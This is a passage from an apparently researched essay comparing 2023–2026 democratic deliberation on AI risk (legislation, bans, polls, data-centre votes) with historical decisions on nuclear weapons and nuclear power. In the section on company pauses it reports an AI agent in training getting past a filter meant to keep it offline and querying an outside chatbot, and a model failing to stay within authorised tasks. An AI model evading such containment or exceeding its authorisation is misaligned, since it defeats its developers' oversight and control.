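The US Senate began by consulting experts at nine closed-door AI Insight Forums, which its Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held between September and December 2023. More than 60 senators attended the first, where the guests included Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg as well as union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. The eighth forum had "doomsday scenarios" in its title, so the Senate had been told about them.

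However, voters could not watch the senators weigh the warning. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended at least 32 billion dollars a year for AI research outside defence and left the committees to write any rules. More than two years later, the Los Angeles Times reported that Congress had still done little to rein in the industry. In April 2026, Sanders livestreamed a 75-minute discussion of existential risk between American and Chinese researchers. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) describes the discussion as a rare event. His September briefing for senators, with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, was private again, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

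The EU went much further than the Senate. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the Parliament and the member states argued over whether to add some, and France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 12 days to do that many. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The dangers listed in the Act's preamble include models that copy themselves and problems of human control. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules or order its model off the European market.

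Elected politicians in Europe disagreed in public about powerful AI and passed a binding law, the EU AI Act. This was deliberation by the standards of representative government. But the Act governs what companies may sell in Europe, so it cannot stop a company in California from building superintelligence. A system that escaped during training could harm Europeans without being sold there.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models based on their size instead of how people used them. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety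 incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature first passed a version that would also have barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

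The California veto is good evidence for the view that ordinary politics counts as deliberation. Both sides lobbied openly, legislators voted, and the governor gave a reason that voters could accept or reject, as Gutmann and Thompson ask representatives to do. But the two legislatures debated how carefully companies should develop and release their models, and legislators who thought nobody should build superintelligence had no bill to vote for.

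### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders introduced such a bill in Congress in September 2026. Eight days earlier, the Future of Life Institute held an all-day event in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. WKAR describes nearly 300 people in a ballroom listening to speakers who all wanted curbs on AI, so the event was not a citizens' assembly, despite its name.

The speakers raised different concerns. Sanders warned that AI could escape human control. Steve Bannon, who spoke next, said, "We're not doomers," and called for American laboratories to expel all Chinese nationals. The actress Ashley Judd talked about sexual deepfakes, and parents described how their children had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, according to The National's *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders* (2026). The coalition's founding text, *The Pro-Human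 AI Declaration* (2026), is just as broad and objects to a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions. A spokesman for the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Sanders, Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck fighting for the same thing. This breadth attracts supporters but makes it hard to tell how many of them joined because of the risk of extinction.

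The event did bring a pause closer to the political mainstream. Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed one the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Sanders then introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate (S. 5493) on 23 September, and Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes how the House bill would work.

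1. Any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations counts as advanced AI, though a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure each year. The EU uses the same number to decide which models need extra testing.
2. Until the new department had its staff and its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market.
3. Afterwards, companies could resume work with federal approval.
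4. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations.

The permanent ban depends on a definition that seems broader in some accounts than in others. The Standard describes it as covering AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. Sanders and Casar's own summary includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the broader wording, a product that a company already sells could be illegal, and a court would have to decide what counts as a "broad range". A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what alarms the bill's supporters but harder to test for safely.

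To address foreign competition, the bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to keep others from building superintelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed proposals of this kind, telling CNN on the weekend before the Pro-Human Assembly, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." Trump called the warnings a hoax. Both men gave the public a reason for rejecting a halt, so by September 2026 American leaders had at least considered one. But they gave their reasons in an interview and in speeches, and no committee had questioned witnesses on the proposal or member had to vote on it.

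In November both versions were still in committee, and no vote had been reported by early December. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters will have to introduce them again. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the new Democratic majority to make a pause and a ban its priority from the first day.

The Democratic majority is too small to override a presidential veto of a ban. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. Few Democrats have said they support the bill, and even if all of them did, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

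Senator Bernie Sanders said in a statement that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". His bill would leave the decision to Congress, which represents only Americans.

### What the midterm voters were asked

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and within hours politicians were saying what the result meant for AI. Their best evidence came from a voter poll that the research firm SSRS conducted for CNN, in which 23 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were crucial to their vote and 33 per cent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, since the networks have shared such surveys before.

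ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) combined AI and data centres in one question. This is a bigger problem than sampling error, since almost 80,000 people answered the demographic questions. Someone kept awake by a data centre's cooling fans, someone who has read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and believes it, and a landowner who wants to sell land for more data centres could all truthfully answer "crucial". The 56 per cent who called AI and data centres at least a major factor may include a great many people bothered by a nearby data centre and hardly any who fear catastrophe, and the poll cannot separate the two groups.

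Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked about AI and data centres separately. Forty-four per cent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, including 54 per cent of those backing Democrats and 34 per cent of those backing Republicans. On data centres, 61 per cent disliked leaders who supported building them nearby, and 8 per cent liked such leaders. Voters worried about their jobs, their children's chatbots or human extinction would all choose the same answer to the question about AI, so the poll does not measure concern about extinction specifically.

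AI's importance also depends on whether respondents must choose between issues. The Cato Institute collected two polls that made them compare or choose.

| Poll | What it measured | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| CNN voter poll | Importance of AI and data centres, rated by itself | Crucial 23%, major factor 33% |
| Pew Research Center | Importance of AI, rated by itself | Very important 44%, 11th of 16 issues |
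| Gallup, in Cato Institute | Rank of AI and data centres | 10th of 11 issues |
| New York Times and Siena, in Cato Institute | Single most important issue | Less than 1% |

The difference explains why two groups of analysts drew opposite lessons from NBC's exit polls. Lau and colleagues note that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI. Cato notes that AI came last in several of the same polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. Both results are possible because voters could call every issue important. Among people who voted for a Democratic House candidate, 62 per cent called corruption crucial and 59 per cent said the same of the cost of living, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*. When CNN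 polled people on the nation's top issue, AI was not one of the answers they could choose.

In a Quinnipiac poll reported in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter AI guardrails. But the pollsters asked about AI by itself, and real candidates also differ on abortion, taxes and Trump. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still predominantly voted Republican.

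At least one congressional candidate campaigned on catastrophic AI risk. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement who won a Democratic nomination in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres, called for a pause on AI models and data centre construction. He said that even a 5 per cent chance of a released bioweapon, entrenched authoritarian rule or a rogue AI hacker was too great, Common Dreams reported. People who voted for him might have agreed with all of this or only wanted lower electricity bills.

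### Local votes on data centres

Local ballot measures came closest to a direct vote on AI. Voters in many communities decided whether to ban, pause or restrict data centres, and most approved the restrictions, though counts differ. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*) report that 40 of 41 measures passed. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts roughly 45 measures, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. The researchers' total includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage, so the counts may differ partly because the sources define a data-centre vote differently.

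Cato adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, between half and two-thirds of the total depending on the count, so the results reflect national opinion less than the totals suggest. The measures also ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and permits.

Unlike the exit polls, these votes were binding and gave people a real option to say no. People rejected the construction of data centres. In August, the survey researchers had asked 1,000 American adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned environmental harm, 15 per cent quality of life and 10 per cent higher utility bills, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Landes argues that rejecting a data centre is a decision about permits and costs, and that treating it as support for a ban on superintelligence misrepresents it.

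The 13 per cent are a reason not to dismiss the connection entirely. CBS News also found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. For some people, a local data centre may be the only part of the AI industry they can refuse.

The number of seats the issue decided is harder to determine. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports that Democratic support rose from 54 to 61 per cent between May and October among people living within about a mile of a data centre, and from 53 to 55 per cent nationally. Few respondents in a national poll live that close to one, so the larger rise could be mostly chance. New centres may also have changed which people counted as living nearby. The August survey found a link between opposing data centres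 and voting Democratic even after allowing for party and ideology, but people who already planned to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's view of data centres.

### Campaign money on both sides

AI executives and investors spent heavily on the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico article by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Musk spent about 224 million dollars supporting Republicans in Texas. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave 116 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave 50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. These totals do not measure what the industry spent to influence AI policy, since Musk in particular has many other political interests.

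Two networks of political committees focused on AI. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and Brockman helped fund, opposed strict regulation. Public First supported stronger guardrails and had ties to Anthropic. They fought in several primaries, where fewer people vote and money can matter more. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator, lost a House primary after the industry spent heavily against him. In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger.

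Candidates backed by the industry's money often lost in November. Democrats won nearly all the statewide races in Texas. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, a committee linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to keep Republican Senator Darline Graham in office, and she lost. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, and her opponent campaigned partly on children's online safety and phone-free schools.

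The spending is poor evidence that voters heard a debate about catastrophic risk. Both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election, when most people were paying attention. Some of the money for safety also came from sources connected to a company building frontier AI. Voters who followed the contest between the networks could choose between fewer and more rules for the industry, but neither network campaigned for the industry to stop.

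### Decisions the companies made alone

OpenAI and Anthropic briefly slowed down while Congress was debating whether slowing down was possible. On 18 August 2026, after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, to prepare the models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

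In September, OpenAI announced another pause after an agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. The pause covered all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The company promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Soon afterwards it shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

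These pauses disprove the strongest form of the claim that nobody can slow down. A leading company stopped work on its best models without a law, a treaty or its rivals' agreement, as Geoffrey Irving had said any leading company could. Amodei's view that a general halt is infeasible could still be right, because the August pauses lasted only weeks and covered part of the work, and the companies could end them whenever they chose. It is still unknown whether a company would stay paused for a year while a competitor overtook it. If anything, the pauses show that a company will accept a delay when its own systems misbehave, not that it will accept one because the public wants it.

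The public learned of these decisions from announcements. Nobody outside the companies set the conditions for resuming, although people well beyond OpenAI had a stake in them.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for the risks, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. An elected president took part, but Congress did not vote on the accord. The signatories also had no reason to propose a halt, since Trump had promised the week before to encourage superintelligence.

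### Deliberation or backlash

People who think collective deliberation began in 2026 can point to what has happened since the election, which Casar called an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising a bill on frontier AI to require audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates have published AI plans. None of this existed when the 2023 open letter asked governments for a moratorium.

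The other reading is that voters were angry about electricity bills, jobs and Trump, and that politicians focused on AI are taking credit for a victory that had other causes. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), based on the AP Voter Poll in all 50 states, describes an electorate exhausted and exasperated by the president. Ninety-eight per cent of those who voted for a Democratic House candidate disapproved of his presidency. In September, the House prepared to vote on a response to public anxiety about AI, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to shield households from the energy costs of data centres.

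The second reading fits the evidence about voters better. They gave mostly local reasons for opposing data centres, they ranked AI low when they had to choose, and no ballot in the country included a question about superintelligence. For legislators, the first reading has more to support it, because some of them now propose a halt, others openly reject one, and the new majority can hold hearings on the dispute. A backlash over electricity prices could therefore lead to a debate about extinction that most voters did not ask for.

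It could also end much sooner. Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia, and that Musk has revived the idea of putting them in space. If the companies move the data centres and Congress holds down electricity bills, Denise will get what she voted for, but Paul will not.

The new Congress has yet to decide where it would hold the larger debate. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker in January, would not rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI. On 1 December his fellow Democrats chose Schumer as their leader. Schumer, who organised the closed forums of 2023, has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

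## How nuclear weapons and nuclear power were decided

In 1946 Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the kind of body that Van Hollen has backed for AI. By then a few physicists had already judged whether an atomic bomb could end life on Earth, and a few officials had decided to drop the bomb on Japanese cities.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. A fission bomb produces enormous heat by splitting heavy nuclei, and at high enough temperatures light nuclei fuse and release more energy. If the nitrogen near the bomb fused and heated the nitrogen around it enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took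 a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the possibility. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe recalled checking the idea himself and finding it "just incredibly unlikely".

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin finished the fullest surviving calculation, a secret report, in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the report's reasoning, which compares the energy a patch of hot air gains with the energy it loses.

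1. Two nitrogen nuclei fuse and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), which heats the nuclei around them.
2. Those nuclei pass some of the heat to electrons.
3. The electrons give it off as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
4. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

The three physicists called the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the safety factor. When it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version they assumed that any two nuclei that met would react, and that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. The safety factor stayed above 1 even then. It shrank as the temperature approached 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees, but Bethe (1946) put the air around a real bomb at about a million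 degrees.

The report ends more cautiously. Teller and his colleagues acknowledged a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they wanted more work because the argument lacked good experiments. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for those experiments and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than they had assumed. Alexander Zucker, who took some of the measurements, recalled that nobody told him directly why the data mattered.

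It is harder to establish how sure the physicists were on the morning of Trinity, 16 July 1945. Bethe said he had no doubt, and Enrico Fermi joked about the risk by taking bets. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty. He and Konopinski apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943 but never published it. The physicists were right, but outsiders cannot check exactly what they had written down when they went ahead.

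### Compton's three in a million

In a 1959 Sunday magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

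Bethe called this nonsense. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in 1976, and he thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the 1946 report, nor any result from which to derive one. Yet Kent infers that Compton probably did give the number, because as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Bethe, whom Kent consulted through an intermediary in 2000, suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". The number is therefore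 worthless as an estimate of the danger, but it may show how much danger Compton would have accepted.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born. Compton could have argued that the risk was worth taking to build the bomb before Hitler did, but nobody outside the project had the chance to disagree.

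Kent wants societies to agree on acceptable limits before a risky experiment, with the help of experts who have no stake in it. His example is a particle collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the planet. Physicists who reviewed the danger had strong theoretical reasons to dismiss it, but in the first version of their paper they also wrote that an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected. People who can calculate a risk well may have given little thought to how much of it is tolerable.

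The public could discuss ignition only after three bombs had exploded. By March 1946, as the navy prepared to test bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, there was "much public discussion," Bethe wrote, about whether a bomb might set off the air or the sea. He told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that this was extremely unlikely, Time reported. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who admitted he was no expert on nuclei, wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked weak to an outsider. He feared that people would turn against science if they learned that the safety argument had been flimsy.

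### The decision to use the bomb

Harry Truman learned what the Manhattan Project was building only after he became president in April 1945. A few congressional leaders already knew and had helped hide about two billion dollars of spending from their colleagues. Secretary of War Henry Stimson then set up the Interim Committee, which met eight times, starting on 9 May. The Nuclear Museum lists its members as Stimson and his assistant, officials from the navy and the State Department, three scientific administrators, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman. No sitting member of Congress belonged to it. On 1 June the committee met executives of DuPont, Westinghouse and two other contractors, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

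The Interim Committee's formal task was to plan for secrecy, publicity and legislation, but it also advised on using the atomic bomb. By early June the committee had recommended using it against a Japanese war plant surrounded by other buildings, as soon as possible and without warning.

On 11 June 1945, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited area first (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). They predicted that other countries would build their own bombs within a few years, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent this. If no agreement followed the first use, they warned, the result would be "a flying start of an unlimited armaments race" (reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). They also doubted that Americans would approve of such an attack if they knew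 what the weapon could do.

James Franck carried the report to Washington the next day. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save and overlooked that, if the bomb were not used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write it, later remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

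The committee's four scientific advisers considered a demonstration of the bomb. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also claimed no "special competence" in political, social or military problems. The Interim Committee sided with them on 21 June. Six days later one of its members, Ralph Bard of the navy, wrote a memorandum saying that Japan should have a few days' warning, but it did not change the decision.

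In July, Compton had the Chicago laboratory poll 150 of its scientists.

| How should the United States use the new weapon? | Share |
|---|---|
| In whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| A demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender | 26% |
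| A public demonstration, but no military use | 11% |
| No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 2% |

Compton later counted 87 per cent as supporting military use if other means failed, by adding the first three rows. Franck could have added the middle three to report that 83 per cent wanted some kind of demonstration first. The most popular answer was also the vaguest, since "a military demonstration in Japan" might mean bombing either a city or an evacuated naval base.

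In May the physicist Leo Szilard went to the White House with an introduction from Albert Einstein to try to see the president, but an official there sent him to Byrnes, who was unmoved. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels to protect the signatories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until 1 August, when Truman was in Europe. Truman apparently never saw it, and the first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

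People inside the project proposed real alternatives in writing and gave reasons for them, some of which later proved right. Dissenters could write to the decision-makers but had no right to an answer. When Gallup asked Americans that month about the bombing of the two cities, 85 per cent approved. By then the bombing had already happened and seemed to have ended the war, so we can't tell from the poll what they would have chosen beforehand.

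### The fight over control

Debate began quickly once the atomic bomb was no longer secret. Oppenheimer wrote to Stimson that he was concerned about the political and military consequences, as Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* recounts. Other scientists formed local associations, which joined in a national federation, and Rabinowitch helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their 1946 book *One World or None* was a bestseller. None of its contributors believed an effective defence against atomic bombs was possible, according to Time's *World War III Preview*.

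The scientists first opposed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. The War Department had begun drafting it before Hiroshima, and the notes of the Interim Committee (1945) for 19 July record that the bill's two draftsmen, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, were present. A House committee planned a single day of hearings in October 1945 and added a second only after scientists protested. Szilard testified on the second day. Senator Brien McMahon then held months of hearings and introduced a rival bill.

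Truman signed McMahon's Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created a civilian commission and gave the federal government a monopoly on fissile material and the plants that made it. Information about weapons became secret from the moment anyone produced it, and some disclosures could be punished by death. Scientists who had campaigned for openness got civilian control, but with stricter secrecy than many of them wanted. Legislators and the press had argued in public for ten months about who should run the technology, but the law did not address whether the country should go on making bombs.

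The question of limiting nuclear weapons went to diplomats. In March 1946 the State Department released the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written largely by a board of consultants that included Oppenheimer. The board reasoned that if every country ran its own uranium plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to find small diversions of material in large, lawful operations. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country caught running one would be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed to intend, and the others would have time to respond. The authority would spread its plants among nations so that none gained too much by seizing those on its soil.

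Truman gave the plan to the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to avoid punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons before any controls, and he refused to give up the veto. Seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded a bomb at Bikini. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission backed the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet support.

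Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspection while only the Americans had the bomb, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviets weren't building one. Bethe later told the historian Martin Sherwin, in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, that the bomb served as a counterweight to the Soviet Union's tremendous superiority in conventional forces in Europe.

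Some historians blame Baruch for making a promising plan unacceptable. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) supports the view that Stalin was unlikely to give up his bomb program for any terms the Americans could have offered. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. If so, better diplomacy in 1946 would not have removed the disagreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

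In autumn 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The debate was almost entirely secret, and Truman overruled them in January 1950. Four years later, as Nautilus notes, officials cited Oppenheimer's reluctance against him at the hearing where he lost his security clearance. The hearing gave other advisers good reason to keep quiet about their doubts over a weapon the government favoured.

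### Votes on nuclear power

Ordinary citizens had a chance to influence decisions about nuclear power that they never had with nuclear weapons, because everyone knew where the plants were and a government could do without them. Austria had finished building its first plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky agreed to let the public decide whether to switch it on. His government had earlier held public debates between experts for and against nuclear power, hoping to reassure people, but people mostly learned that experts disagreed.

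On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters rejected opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, a margin of under 30,000 votes out of nearly 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives may have voted against him rather than the reactor. Even so, parliament banned nuclear power within weeks, and Zwentendorf never produced any nuclear electricity. Parliament added the ban to the constitution in 1999.

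Austria was still able to refuse the Zwentendorf nuclear plant after paying for it, even though Collingridge's dilemma would suggest it was too late. This was partly because nobody yet depended on the plant for power. Austria could also afford the loss and had other ways of generating electricity, including a coal plant that it later built nearby.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Sweden had six reactors running at the time, and six more were finished or under construction.

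| Option | Main supporters | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Moderates | Use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | Much the same, with more energy saving and public ownership | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party, Left Party Communists | Build no more and close the six within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank | | | 3.3% |

Fifty-eight per cent had voted to run twelve reactors, twice as many as were then in use, yet nearly everyone had voted for an option that promised to end nuclear power eventually. Voters who wanted to keep it permanently had no option to choose. Most forums on AI have lacked the opposite option, "do not build this".

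Sweden's referendum was advisory. Parliament allowed the twelve reactors to be completed and set 2010 as the date for closing the last of them. It abandoned the deadline in 1997, allowed companies to replace old reactors in 2010, and removed the limit on the number of reactors in 2023. Six are still running. Parties were entitled to change their minds over four decades, especially once climate change became a reason to keep low-carbon power. But Austria's yes-or-no vote, though close, was harder to reinterpret than Sweden's choice between three kinds of phase-out. Sweden's reactors were also supplying homes and factories as the deadline approached.

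### What carries over to AI

Secrecy limited public deliberation about nuclear weapons in 1945 much more than it limits deliberation about AI in 2026. Franck had to hope that one busy official would read his report, whereas Jacob Coxon's posts about resigning from Anthropic got 24 million views in two days. AI companies have published their fears and much of their research, but they still control access to their most capable models and internal tests. An outsider who wants to check a safety claim may therefore be no better placed than Bridgman was.

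Truman could have stopped the bomb with an order because the government owned it. A president who wanted to stop superintelligence would have to force private companies to stop developing it, probably with a new law. The Atomic Energy Act shows that Congress can take a technology out of private hands within a year, but Congress passed the act after two cities had been destroyed, and the industry barely existed outside the government's project.

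The war made delay look dangerous, much as competition with China does now. The scientists had feared a German bomb, although Germany had mostly given up on building one by 1942. Germany surrendered the day before the Interim Committee first met. The work continued against Japan, which was nowhere near having a bomb, so the original reason for racing was gone. American officials who cite competition with China could say in advance what evidence about Chinese AI would lead them to slow down.

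The Acheson–Lilienthal plan relied on bombs being impossible to make without uranium and large, conspicuous plants. Training a frontier model similarly takes vast numbers of specialised chips in data centres that neighbours can see, so an inspector would have somewhere to start. Once training ends, however, the model is a set of files that a thief can copy and run elsewhere. While nuclear inspectors can still count warheads years after they are made, controls on AI would have to work before or during training.

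The main difference between the ignition scare and AI risk is that physicists could calculate the energy gains and losses, exaggerate every uncertain number in the dangerous direction, and still get a reassuring answer. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for loss of control. Their median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 2024 survey was 10 per cent, more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. No government has said what limit it would accept. The companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit promised to set their own limits, as Compton did if Buck quoted him correctly.

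## How genetic engineering, embryo research and modified crops were decided

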